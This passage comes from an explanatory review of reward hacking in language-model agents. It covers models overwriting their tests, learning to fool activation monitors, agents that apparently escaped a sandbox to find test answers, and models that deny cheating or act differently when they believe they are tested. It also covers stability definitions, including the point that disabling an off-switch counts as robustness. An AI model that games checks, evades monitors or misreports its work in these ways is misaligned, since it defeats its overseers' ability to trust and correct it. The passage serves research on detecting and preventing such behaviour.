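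| Preference As Reward | One reference response per prompt | One language model, two datasets | 70.8% wins after one pass, against 0.1% | No higher peak; hacking only delayed |
| Reference resets | Reset interval; KL weight | Summaries and instructions | 78.1% wins, against 62.2% for a fixed reference | Less effective than KL on some instruction tests |
| Gradient penalty | Penalty weight | Instructions and mathematics | 67.8% correct, against 55.5% for KL | Could favour broad regions where the proxy is wrong |
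| Rejecting updates | Hack-free experience; a model of the environment | Four gridworlds, three simulated robots | Close to training on the true reward in all seven | Accepts hacks that the initial reward model already values |
| Calibrated selection | True reward on about 200 examples | Science questions and mathematics | 62.8% correct, against 59.4% for best-of-$n$ | Little gain with a strong reference model |

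## Language models that exploit their tests, from 2024

Until about 2024, the reward for training a language model usually came from a reward model. Developers then began to train models on outcomes that a program can check, such as whether a sum is right or whether code passes its unit tests (short programs that run the code on sample inputs and check that the output is correct). Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, date the general adoption of this practice to the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 2025.

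The proxy was now a program, which checks only what its programmers thought to check and may run on the same machine as the code it is checking. A model can therefore pass without doing the task, either by writing code that works only on the known test cases or by interfering with the tests. Interfering with the tests is a form of reward tampering, which a chatbot trained on a reward model has little opportunity to do because it has no access to the system that computes its score. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have published alongside their models, starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, as evidence that leading models hack their rewards.

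The reinforcement-learning experiments below all use some version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each problem the model writes a group of answers, often 16. Training then makes answer $i$ more or less likely according to its advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group.

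Suppose that code earns 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing every test. On a hard problem, only one of 16 answers passes, and it does so by cheating. Its advantage is 3.9, while each of the others has an advantage of −0.26. If eight honest answers had also passed, they and the cheating answer would each have had an advantage of only 0.88. Training therefore reinforces cheating most strongly when honest answers rarely pass.

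### Failure, retreat and return

Wu and Tang observed this effect in two small models, Microsoft's 4-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini-instruct and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Both date from just before reinforcement learning on checkable outcomes became routine, so earlier training of that kind could not explain any cheating. Wu and Tang trained them for 200 steps on medium and hard programming problems from the LeetCode website, with the rewards described above. The models could overwrite the function that ran the tests, though the prompt did not suggest this.

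In roughly the first 10 steps, the models tried to replace the tests in many of their answers. Most of these attempts failed because the models wrote tests that their own code could not pass. Between about steps 10 and 25, the models mostly gave up cheating and tried to solve the problems, with little success. From about step 25 they went back to replacing the tests, this time with code that checked nothing, and cheating dominated the rest of training. Both models followed this pattern with all five random seeds, despite a small KL penalty.

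After training, Phi-4-mini cheated on 99.9 per cent of test problems when it had the chance, and Llama on 78.9 per cent. When they could not cheat, Phi-4-mini solved 1.2 per cent of the problems and Llama 1.9 per cent. The same models trained without access to the tests solved 15.2 and 6.8 per cent, respectively.

Two further experiments support the idea that models return to cheating when they earn too little reward for honest solutions. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving honestly and never returned to cheating, while Llama, which solved fewer of them, did. The researchers then limited how many correct answers could count towards the update, allowing at most 50, 40, 30, 20 or 10 of the 256 answers written at each step. The lower the cap, the sooner both models returned to cheating. The second experiment is the better test because the problems stayed the same and only the reward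 for solving them changed.

Wu and Tang also suggest that a model learns what a passing answer looks like during the honest phase, which helps it cheat better later. The capped runs give little support for this, since successful cheating came sooner when the honest phase was shorter.

The setting is artificial, and the researchers acknowledge that denying a model access to its tests is simpler than any remedy they studied. But designers cannot always find every loophole in advance, and the effect of scarce reward should not depend on which loophole they missed.

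### Penalising what a monitor detects

If designers cannot close a loophole, they can use a monitor to detect cheating and reduce the reward when it finds any. The monitor may be a fixed rule, another language model acting as a judge, or a probe (a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations).

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, compared ways to limit cheating in Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. In one environment, the model could overwrite its coding tests. In the other, a medical conversation, it earned part of its reward for sycophancy. The researchers penalised flagged responses or left them out of training. They also tried inoculation prompting, which involves asking the model to cheat during training so that it is less likely to cheat later without being asked. Models trained with the best interventions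 matched those trained without a loophole and showed no significant increase in cheating.

In the coding environment, the untreated model's cheating rate rose from almost zero to about 79 per cent. Penalising the responses flagged by a perfect monitor kept the rate near zero, and discarding them instead left it at 0.9 per cent. With imperfect monitors, most runs ended with either almost no cheating or a rate of 40 to 60 per cent. The results of inoculation prompting also varied widely between runs.

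A monitor's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of how well it prevented cheating. When the researchers used a probe that was 80 per cent accurate during training as a penalty, the model did not cheat. With a simulated monitor that was 90 per cent accurate, the cheating rate averaged 15 per cent because one run went badly wrong. There were only three runs per setting, so much of this difference may be due to chance. An AI judge that was right only about half the time still prevented some cheating because it caught most of the hacks, but it also penalised a lot of honest work, and the model learned less.

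Two later studies found more basic problems. Ward and colleagues found that a penalty eliminated the hacks their monitor could detect, but the model still cheated undetected on about 26 per cent of attempts. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, found that most penalties added directly to the training loss had stopped preventing cheating by step 720. Each study also found a method that kept working.

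### Gradient routing

Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on an arithmetic game in which it had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The model returned both its solution and the code that checked it, which allowed three kinds of cheating. A monitor could detect only one of them. After training with a penalty, the model never cheated in that way, so a designer who relied on the monitor would have concluded that the model was honest.

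Their alternative, gradient routing, does not change the reward and instead uses the monitor to determine which part of the network learns from each response. The designers add two sets of neurons to the model, called "retain" and "forget". A response that the monitor does not flag trains both sets, and a flagged one trains only the forget set. After training, the designers delete the forget set. The model earns no extra reward by hiding its cheating, because the monitor's output never affects the reward.

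The retain set must also be able to work alone, so the researchers trained it separately, with the forget set switched off, on ordinary coding problems that offered no way to cheat.

The model cheated in the detectable way on up to 38 per cent of attempts before the deletion, and cheating of every kind fell almost to zero afterwards. On a version of the game with no loopholes, the share of problems the model solved was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. A model with the same extra neurons but no routing still cheated on about 22 per cent of attempts after the deletion.

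The undetected kinds of cheating disappeared too, even though unflagged cheating trains both sets, because the model hardly ever tried them in this game. It was already earning full reward by the detectable method, so it had little to gain from finding another.

That explanation does not cover all the results. In one of six toy environments, a very small model answered simple questions and earned a bonus for using certain words, so it scored more for calling a banana "actually yellow" or "indeed yellow" than just "yellow". The monitor missed "indeed", and a model trained with a penalty learned to use that word all the time. In some of these environments the model kept sampling undetected hacks throughout training, yet deleting the forget set still reduced cheating more than any other method the researchers tried. They suggest that the forget set had already learned to cheat in general, so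 the retain set learned less from undetected hacks, but they call their evidence for this limited.

Gradient routing often left the model worse at its task than a penalty did. It can fail completely if the model starts cheating on every attempt, because the model then has no honest attempts to learn from. In two of the toy environments, task performance fell nearly to zero when the researchers did not train the retain set separately. The researchers chose environments and simple rule-based monitors for which penalties were known to fail, so the 26 per cent is not an estimate of how often penalties fail in practice.

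### Why some penalties wore off

Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on programming-contest problems. The instructions described three known weaknesses in the program that ran the tests and told the model not to exploit them. An earlier version trained this way for 360 steps had still learned to exploit them often.

The researchers built their monitors before any cheating appeared. They had another language model write examples of honest and dishonest work, ran these through the untrained model, and fitted classifiers to its activations. Their main monitor later flagged all 278 cheating responses in a test set from the trained model, and 14 of the 275 other responses.

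They then used the monitors in two ways. The first added a penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RL}} + \lambda P,$$

where $P$ grows with the monitor's score and $\lambda$ is its weight. The learning algorithm calculates how each of the model's parameters affects that score and adjusts them to lower it. It can do this by changing the activations that the monitor reads, whether or not the model stops cheating.

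Of 12 runs with this kind of penalty, covering four monitors and three random seeds, only two still had little cheating at step 720. Even in those two, the monitor no longer flagged known cheating responses when the researchers ran them through the model. The main monitor still scored cheating passages higher than honest ones, but the scores had fallen below the original alarm threshold. Resetting the threshold during training might help, though the researchers have not tested this.

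The second way was to subtract 4 points from the reward for each token that the monitor flagged, and to withhold the 4-point bonus for passing the tests if a response was heavily flagged. Cheating stayed near zero for all 720 steps with all three seeds, and the models solved more new problems honestly than those trained without a monitor. A simple linear probe worked as well as the main monitor. A cruder one flagged ordinary text, and the reward fell to zero within 90 steps.

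The most likely reason for the difference is that the reward indicates only which responses did well, not how to alter the activations to fool the monitor. The model would have to find a way to evade the monitor by trial and error. This is still a penalty on detected hacks, so it should have the same weakness as the penalty in the arithmetic game if the monitor misses an entire kind of cheating, although the monitor missed almost nothing in this test. Neither study tested the other's method.

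Wu and Tang had more modest success with a similar idea. From pairs of sentences about honest and dishonest ways to meet a target, they found a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to taking shortcuts. If a response scores above its group's average on that direction, by $z$ standard deviations, they change its reward to

$$r' = r\left(1 - \frac{\alpha}{1 + e^{-z}}\right).$$

At $z = 1$ and $\alpha = 1$, a reward of 3.5 shrinks to 0.94, which is still more than the reward for an honest failure. At $\alpha = 2$ it becomes −1.6. This probably explains why Phi-4-mini's cheating rate fell from 84.0 per cent at $\alpha = 1$ to 24.9 per cent at $\alpha = 2$. Llama's rate fell to 15.1 per cent at $\alpha = 2$. With a penalty from an AI judge, the rates were 31.6 per cent for Phi-4-mini and 23.6 per cent for Llama.

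### The safety gridworlds as text

*AI Safety Gridworlds*, the 2017 test suite that includes the Box puzzle, lets researchers study the gap between a proxy and the true objective with fewer resources. In some of its puzzles, the agent's visible reward differs from the hidden performance score. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses one in which an item gives 5 visible points but makes 90 per cent of the agent's later actions random. The hidden score cancels those 5 points. The study also rewrites five of the safety problems as office tasks, such as migrating a database.

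In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models all nine original puzzles as grids of text characters. The prompt showed the grid and listed the possible actions but did not explain the goal or the rewards.

Some models exploited the visible reward without any training on the puzzles. In Boat Race, the agent earns points for crossing arrow tiles but is supposed to complete laps. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped on and off the same tile, much as the CoastRunners agent circled its lagoon. Its hidden score was 12.7, compared with 48.4 for Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which drove round the track. Explaining the goal to another version of Qwen3 raised its hidden score from −9.1 to 22.0, so it had failed partly because it didn't know the goal.

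A model can also get a good hidden score by accident. In a puzzle that tests whether a model accepts shutdown, the Thinking model scored well because it wrongly treated the tile that switches it off as something to collect and walked into it.

The researchers then trained four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward. Before training, all four did badly on both the visible and hidden scores, without the gap between the two scores that appeared later. The table shows approximate scores for the two larger models after training. In Absent Supervisor, taking a short cut lowers the visible score only when a supervisor is present, but always lowers the hidden score.

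| Puzzle | Model size | Visible reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | 7 billion | 25 | 10 |
| Absent Supervisor | 14 billion | 40 | 25 |
| Boat Race | 7 and 14 billion | 22 | 0 |

(The 7-billion figures for Absent Supervisor come from two of three runs, since the third stalled. The 14-billion runs on both puzzles stopped before training had fully settled.)

Reinforcement learning therefore created the gap. But these figures do not show over-optimisation in the strict sense, because the hidden score did not rise and then fall. In Absent Supervisor, it improved along with the visible reward, but by less, so the proxy that the models were hacking was still partly useful.

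Çağatan and Zhao attribute the exploits to a lack of exploration. The models could read the grid well enough to find a rewarding trick almost immediately, and GRPO then reinforced it before they had tried the intended route. Giving credit for individual steps instead of whole episodes did not help, nor did a longer record of past moves. A prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed the exploits. A small bonus for randomness had no effect on them, while one ten times as large made the models incoherent.

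Training could go wrong even when the visible reward was correct. In a puzzle about crossing an island safely, each step lost the model a point, and smaller models learned to walk into the water because drowning ended the episode sooner than wandering about. The model found the real goal in one 14-billion-parameter run, but not in others. The researchers only tried fixes for exploration and credit assignment, so these results provide little evidence about whether penalties would work.

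### How often current models cheat

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a reward-hacking benchmark of 20 models, which measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
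| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The figures for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash are from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the launch.

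On these tasks, cheating is now rare in some leading models and routine in others. A low rate does not rule out serious incidents. In July 2026, according to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The same month, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five models in a study by the UK's AI Security Institute had cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

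Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the safety report published with the models in September, raised the company's estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests.

None of these results can be converted into a rate on another test. Gray Swan gives Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 the same rate, but peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reports that on a different benchmark Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 per cent of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30 per cent. The choice of tasks alone could produce such a difference. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in any other scores 4 per cent on a suite of 25 scenarios that includes it, and 10 per cent on a suite of 10.

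The suites also count different things as cheating. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that Gray Swan's definition includes crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one example, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. Under a narrower definition, such as passing a check without doing the work, the deletion would be a harmful side effect, not a hack.

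How often models cheat also depends on what they have seen other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on six leading models working in teams. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted anything. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent did. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent still cheated.

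Models may also behave differently if they know they are being tested. peralice added one line to a task that tempts agents to cheat, telling them that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53. The experiment used a single environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

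Anthropic's own tests gave similar results. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the system card for Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of the transcripts from an automated audit, the model's internal activations suggested that it took the situation for a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36 per cent. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). As cheema objects, the card gives little idea of how the model's behaviour changed as a result, so nobody can use these figures to correct a cheating rate.

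Measuring cheating also depends on recognising it. Fable 5.2's descriptions of a few of its solutions gave different numbers from the ones in the code. The descriptions were so plausible that when peralice's graders flagged these solutions, the flags at first looked like false alarms. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants hacks in a standard set of coding tasks so that a program, rather than a human or AI judge, can detect when a model uses one. This makes the count for planted hacks more reliable, but it cannot show how often a model finds loopholes that nobody planted.

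## What it can mean for an agent to be stable

A cheating rate describes a model at one point in its training, on one set of tasks. It does not show whether the behaviour would last if the task ran longer, something disturbed the agent, or training continued. Researchers call behaviour that lasts *stable*, but they use the word for at least six properties, and an agent can have one without the others.

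### Returning after a push

The oldest definition comes from control theory, the mathematics of keeping machines such as aircraft on course. Let $x_t$ be the system's state at step $t$, with the goal state at 0. The goal is stable if a system that starts near it stays near it: for any distance $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a distance $\delta > 0$ such that a system starting within $\delta$ of the goal never gets further than $\varepsilon$ from it. The goal is *asymptotically stable* if a system that starts close enough also returns to it. The *region of attraction* is the set of states from which the system returns to the goal.

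Nobody can follow every possible path, so engineers use a shortcut that the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published in 1892. They look for a function $v$ that is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step:

$$v\big(f(x, \pi(x))\big) < v(x),$$

where $f(x, a)$ is the state that follows action $a$ in state $x$. If this holds at every state other than the goal where $v(x) \le c$, all those states are in the region of attraction, provided that $f$ has no sudden jumps. The system goes downhill on $v$ until it reaches the bottom.

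For example, suppose a system doubles its distance from the goal on every step unless the agent pushes back, and the agent can push by at most 1. The agent's policy is to push back by 1.5 times the distance, up to that limit. From 0.9, the distance goes to 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.15, and continues towards zero. From 1.1, it goes to 1.2, 1.4 and 1.8, and grows without limit. With $v = x^2$, the condition holds everywhere between −1 and 1, which is the region of attraction.

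A motor balancing a pendulum has the same difficulty, because beyond a certain angle it is too weak to stop the fall. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, trained a neural network to balance a simulated pendulum without letting it fall. The agent did not know $f$ exactly, so it fitted a statistical model with a margin of error, and treated a state as safe only if $v$ would decrease even under the most pessimistic prediction. It gathered data only where it could still recover. As the data narrowed the margin of error, the known safe region grew. The agent's initial model understated the pendulum's mass and ignored friction. After 50 measurements, its estimated safe region had grown and still lay inside the true one.

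The method needs a starting policy that is already safe near the goal, and a suitable $v$. It also has to check a grid of states, which becomes impractical when a state has many dimensions. For a language model, it isn't obvious what $v$, or even $x$, would be.

The definition does not require the goal state to be good. A policy that returned a patient's glucose to a dangerously high level after every meal would be asymptotically stable.

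### Being able to get home

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) requires only that an exploring agent be able to return if someone calls it back, since such an agent is usually not trying to return anywhere. A robot helicopter that has crashed cannot take off again, but most earlier theory assumed that an agent can get from any state to any other, so that no mistake is permanent.

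In their definition, the agent starts at a home state $s_0$ and follows an exploring policy $\pi_o$ until a recall at some random time $T$. It then switches to a return policy $\pi_r$. The exploring policy is *δ-safe* if there is a return policy for which

$$P\big(\text{the agent reaches } s_0 \text{ from } S_T \mid \pi_o, \pi_r\big) \ge \delta.$$

The probability covers both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about how its world works.

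Moldovan and Abbeel show why simpler definitions fail. Designers cannot simply label states as safe or unsafe, because the same action can belong to a safe policy or an unsafe one, depending on how often the agent repeats it. It is also not enough for a way home to exist. Suppose an agent drops through a trapdoor into a room with two exits, one leading home and the other into a pit, and does not know which is which. A way home certainly exists, but any policy leads the agent home only half the time.

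Averaging over the possible worlds can also mislead. Suppose a door either always opens or never does, with equal probability. An agent that averages the two will treat each push as having an independent 50 per cent chance of success, and conclude that ten pushes have a 99.9 per cent chance of opening the door, when the true chance is still 50 per cent.

Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient method that always works. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore replaced the condition with a stricter one that a computer can check quickly but also rules out some safe policies.

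An agent can pass a returnability test and still come to harm. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause simulated a rover on 120 by 70 metres of Martian terrain that included a crater. A version that checked only returnability explored unsafely, because every place on its map counted as reachable from every other. A version that checked only the safety of each move soon reached a spot with no safe path to its next target. The rover that checked both explored over 80 per cent of the area it could safely reach.

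The result also depends on whether home is defined as a location or as a state of the whole environment. In the six-cell room with the vase, an agent that has walked through the vase can easily return to the top-left cell, but never to the state in which it stands in that cell and the vase is whole.

### Reaching a target despite disturbance

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) treats the agent and its surroundings as one physical system. It defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move from any point in a broad basin of attraction to a much smaller set of target configurations, even if something disturbs it on the way. A team of builders and their site are one example. If someone removes a wall overnight, the builders replace it the next day, and the site still ends up as the planned house.

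One can test a system by disturbing it and seeing where it ends up. Flint gives a short program that finds the square root of 2 by repeatedly adjusting an estimate $x$ to reduce $(x^2 - 2)^2$. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, it usually still reaches the right answer. The basin of estimates that lead to $\sqrt{2}$ is smaller than Flint's, which includes every number the computer can represent. Overwriting the estimate with −1 leads to $-\sqrt{2}$, while 100 makes the next estimate about −3,900 and later ones even further off.

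A satellite in orbit fails the test because, after a slight nudge, it stays close to its old orbit but has no tendency to return to it. A bottle cap also fails, because it keeps water in the bottle but does not bring back any that has escaped.

*Defining optimization* raises the objection that most definitions count anything with an attractor as optimising, whereas people are usually interested in optimisation because it is surprising or impressive. Flint accepts that a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley counts, and treats it as different only in degree from a robot that pushes the ball there. The robot can get the ball over a barrier that would otherwise stop it.

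A more serious problem for safety is that switching an agent off is also a disturbance. An agent that disables its off-switch will reach its target from more situations than one that leaves the switch alone, so it is more robust by this definition.

Flint's idea of *retargetability* partly addresses this. A system is retargetable if a tiny change gives it a different target without making it less robust. Someone can send a vase-moving robot to a new place by changing a few numbers in its memory, whereas changing the shape of a tree's leaves requires altering the genes in all its cells. A robust agent is less worrying if its designers can still retarget it, but the definition of an optimizing system doesn't require this.

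### Priorities that survive reconsideration

An agent that can reason about its own goals might change them without outside pressure. A property of an AI system is *reflectively stable* if the system would keep it when given the choice to modify itself. In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) take this definition from Eliezer Yudkowsky and ask whether language models are likely to need such stability.

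They argue that a useful skill, knowing when to reconsider a goal, could reveal hidden instability. An agent on a long project has a stack of goals, such as helping its user, writing a report, getting data from a website and repairing a broken login. If the website has closed, the agent should go back up the stack and find another source. Under their criterion, an agent should step back when reconsidering any goal in the stack, given everything it now knows, would change what it does next. An agent that applied this criterion to the whole stack would eventually reconsider helping its user. If it would abandon that goal on reflection, becoming better at planning would also make it misaligned.

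Lucassen and colleagues looked for both parts of this problem in GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, two OpenAI models from 2023. To study stepping back, they gave the models quadratic equations with no simple factors and told them to begin by factoring. They interrupted the work at intervals and asked the models whether to change method. GPT-4 became more likely to say yes shortly before it actually switched. GPT-3.5-turbo showed no such pattern.

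To study unstable preferences, the researchers asked the models to choose between pairs of cards from the game Dominion, and looked for cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. An agent with these preferences will pay a little for each swap and end up where it started, with less money. Over 50 random sets of six cards, GPT-4 had fewer cycles on average than GPT-3.5-turbo. When the researchers pointed out a cycle and asked whether to remove it, GPT-4 always chose to under all six wordings of the question, while GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes kept it.

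Lucassen and colleagues offer two interpretations. More capable models may be approaching a consistent set of preferences that includes accepting correction, or they may be losing the inconsistencies that have so far made them easy to correct. The experiment cannot distinguish between these interpretations, and a model's willingness to make its opinions about playing cards more consistent is weak evidence about what it would do with its most basic goals.

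Reflective stability preserves bad goals as well as good ones. An agent that cared only about points would refuse any change that made it stop caring about them. Opryshko and colleagues' agent has the same weakness, because it keeps any hack that its current estimates favour. Some goals that sound safe, such as satisficing, are not reflectively stable, since a satisficer may decide to build a maximiser.

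### Holding up under further training

The definition closest to the problem of over-optimisation concerns the policy during training. A policy $\pi_t$ is stable in this sense if true performance never falls below its present level when training goes on:

$$J(\pi_{t+k}) \ge J(\pi_t) \quad \text{for every } k > 0.$$

Two methods can reach equally good policies but differ in whether the policies stay good as training continues. Fu and colleagues trained models on ordinary and bounded rewards. The models were about equally good at their best checkpoints, but only the one trained on the bounded reward was still good after a full pass through the data.

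Berkenkamp and colleagues' method comes close to a formal guarantee of this kind. It rejects any update that shrinks the region of attraction, and the agent can return to the previous policy, which is safe. The agent can detect such updates because it can estimate the region from data. If designers could measure the true objective $J$ after each update, they could apply the same rule and discard every update that lowered it. Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule needs only a bound on the angle between the two rewards, but its guarantee holds only up to the point where training stops.

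This definition can reject good training runs. If the true score goes from 50 to 45 and then to 60, the starting policy counts as unstable, although training raised the score by 10 points overall.

A very bad policy can also be stable in this sense, since a score that has already collapsed may be unable to fall further. Once Wu and Tang's models had settled into replacing their tests, more training did little further damage.

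### Staying within a band

In biology, *homeostasis* is the process by which a body keeps quantities such as temperature and blood sugar within a range, where too much and too little are both harmful. An agent with a homeostatic goal is penalised for departing from a target value in either direction, so unlike a satisficer, it has a reason to avoid overshooting.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether language models can pursue such goals over many steps. In the simplest task, the model sees a quantity $x_t$ with a target of 100 and chooses a whole number $u_t$ of units to consume. The quantity then changes to

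$$x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + \xi_t,$$

where $\xi_t$ is a random drift that averages −1. An agent that consumes about 1 unit per step on average will therefore stay near the target. A deviation of up to 10 costs nothing. Beyond that, the agent pays 10 for every unit of the whole deviation, so a deviation of 11 costs 110.

The model cannot consume a negative amount, so if the quantity is too high, it can only consume nothing and wait. A quantity 50 above the target takes about 40 steps to drift back to within 10 of it.

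The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, both small models from 2024. Each did 10 runs of 100 steps. With one quantity to control, both mostly succeeded, including at waiting. They struggled when they had to control two independent quantities, each with its own target. The table shows part of one run by GPT-4o-mini, which had managed both quantities well at first.

| Step | Units consumed of A and B | Deviation of A | Deviation of B | Cost of B's deviation |
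|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 0, 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 42 | 0, 4 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| 51 | 0, 8 | 1 | 37 | 370 |
| 91 | 0, 10 | 1 | 210 | 2,100 |
| 100 | 6, 3 | 5 | 227 | 2,270 |

From step 42, the model kept consuming B although B was already above its target. In another run, it increased its consumption of B by 5 units at nearly every step, reaching 325 units in a single step, and finished 10,978 units above the target. At 10 per unit, the penalty for the last step alone is almost 110,000.

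Losing track of the task does not easily explain this behaviour, because the model went on controlling A competently. It needed only the two current values to choose well, and its conversation history was far from filling its context window. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspect that the models start imitating their own recent actions instead of following the instructions. The abstract of a later version of *BioBlue* describes it as an open question why this happens only with several objectives.

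Another task had no upper limits, but each extra unit of a resource was worth less than the last, so the best strategy was to collect two resources about equally. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku began by splitting its 10 units between them. By step 11 it was putting all 10 into the first resource, and it did the same on the final steps, ending with 1,076 units of one and 154 of the other. Telling the models that balance was beneficial improved the results but did not prevent such runs.

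The paper prints selected failures but no overall failure rates, so it doesn't show how common they were. Both models are also far behind those of late 2026, and the February 2026 revision added no newer ones. *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint* (Pihlakas, 2025) describes planned tests on more models and a "Runaway Index" based on how often and how early the failures occur. Goal-drift scores are a related measure of how far an agent has departed from the goal it was given. In the planned tests, a program would flag a model that had maximised one quantity, against the correct action, for more than a set number of steps, and could then erase the recent conversation back to a savepoint. The post contains no results, but the savepoint test would be informative because a model that is imitating itself should recover once its recent actions are gone.

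Even an agent that always stayed within its band could be dangerous, because a bounded goal limits the quantity but not the effort spent controlling it. Suppose an agent has to keep exactly 100 paperclips in a bin, and estimates a 1 per cent chance that someone will take 20 of them, which would incur a penalty of 200. Its expected penalty is 2, and it can lower that by adding a lock, then a guard, then a fortress. Penalising effort may not help, since the agent could write a second program with the same goal but no penalty for effort.

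One reply is that an agent should have many bounded goals, so that an extreme effort towards one would push others out of their target ranges. This works when the effort affects one of those other goals. Otherwise, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about omitted attributes suggests that the damage would shift to whatever the designers left out.

### When the stable behaviour is a reward hack

Suppose the CoastRunners boat can only follow the course (proxy 4, true value 5) or turn into the lagoon (proxy 5, true value 2), with the same rewards as in the triangle example. Let $p$ be the probability that it turns into the lagoon. In a simple model of training, each update multiplies the odds of an action by $e$, about 2.7, for every point by which its proxy reward exceeds the alternative's. Each update then gives the best policy under a KL penalty with a weight of 1, and the reference policy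 is reset to the current policy after each update.

If $p$ starts at 1 in 1,000, it reaches 96 per cent after ten updates. The true value falls from almost 5 to 2.1, then settles at 2. A boat that never turned in would stay on the course forever, but any nonzero chance of turning in grows, so the honest policy is unstable. The hack is asymptotically stable, with $v = 1 - p$ as a Lyapunov function. If the designers reset $p$ to one half and resumed the same training, the boat would turn in 99 per cent of the time after five updates.

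The settled hack meets most of the definitions.

| Kind of stability | Does the settled hack have it? |
|---|---|
| Control theory | Yes, training restores it after a push |
| Returnability | Yes, if the boat can still drive back to the start |
| Flint's definition | Yes, training leads to it from almost any policy |
| Reflective stability | Yes, if the agent could reflect and cared only about points |
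| Further training | Yes, because the true value has stopped falling |
| Homeostasis | No, because the score has no upper limit |

Designers who want a stable agent therefore have to specify the behaviour they want to last, in terms of the true objective. They could set a lowest acceptable true value $j$ and require that

$$J(\pi_{t+k}) \ge j \quad \text{for every } k \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } K,$$

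even after any disturbance up to an agreed size. With $j = 4$, the settled hack fails at once, because its true value is 2. Leaving disturbances aside, the boat that starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning in passes if $K$ is 6 and fails if $K$ is 7, since the seventh update takes its true value from 4.1 to 3.4. Its proxy reward rises at every one of those updates, so the designers would have to measure $J$ itself to notice.

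## Changing an agent's goal at a checkpoint

A hack that is stable under one reward may be unstable under another, so changing the goal partway through training can, in theory, restore good behaviour. In the simple model of training above, each update multiplied the odds that the CoastRunners boat turned into the lagoon by $e$. If the designers cut the lagoon's proxy reward from 5 to 3, one point below the course's, each update divides those odds by $e$ instead. Ten updates on the new reward then undo ten on the old one, and the boat again turns into the lagoon 1 time in 1,000.

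Changing the goal of a real agent is harder. People use "changing the goal" for four different interventions: giving a running agent new instructions, training it further on a corrected reward or better examples, returning it to an earlier checkpoint, and editing its weights. New instructions change only the agent's input, not its weights.

### New instructions to a running agent

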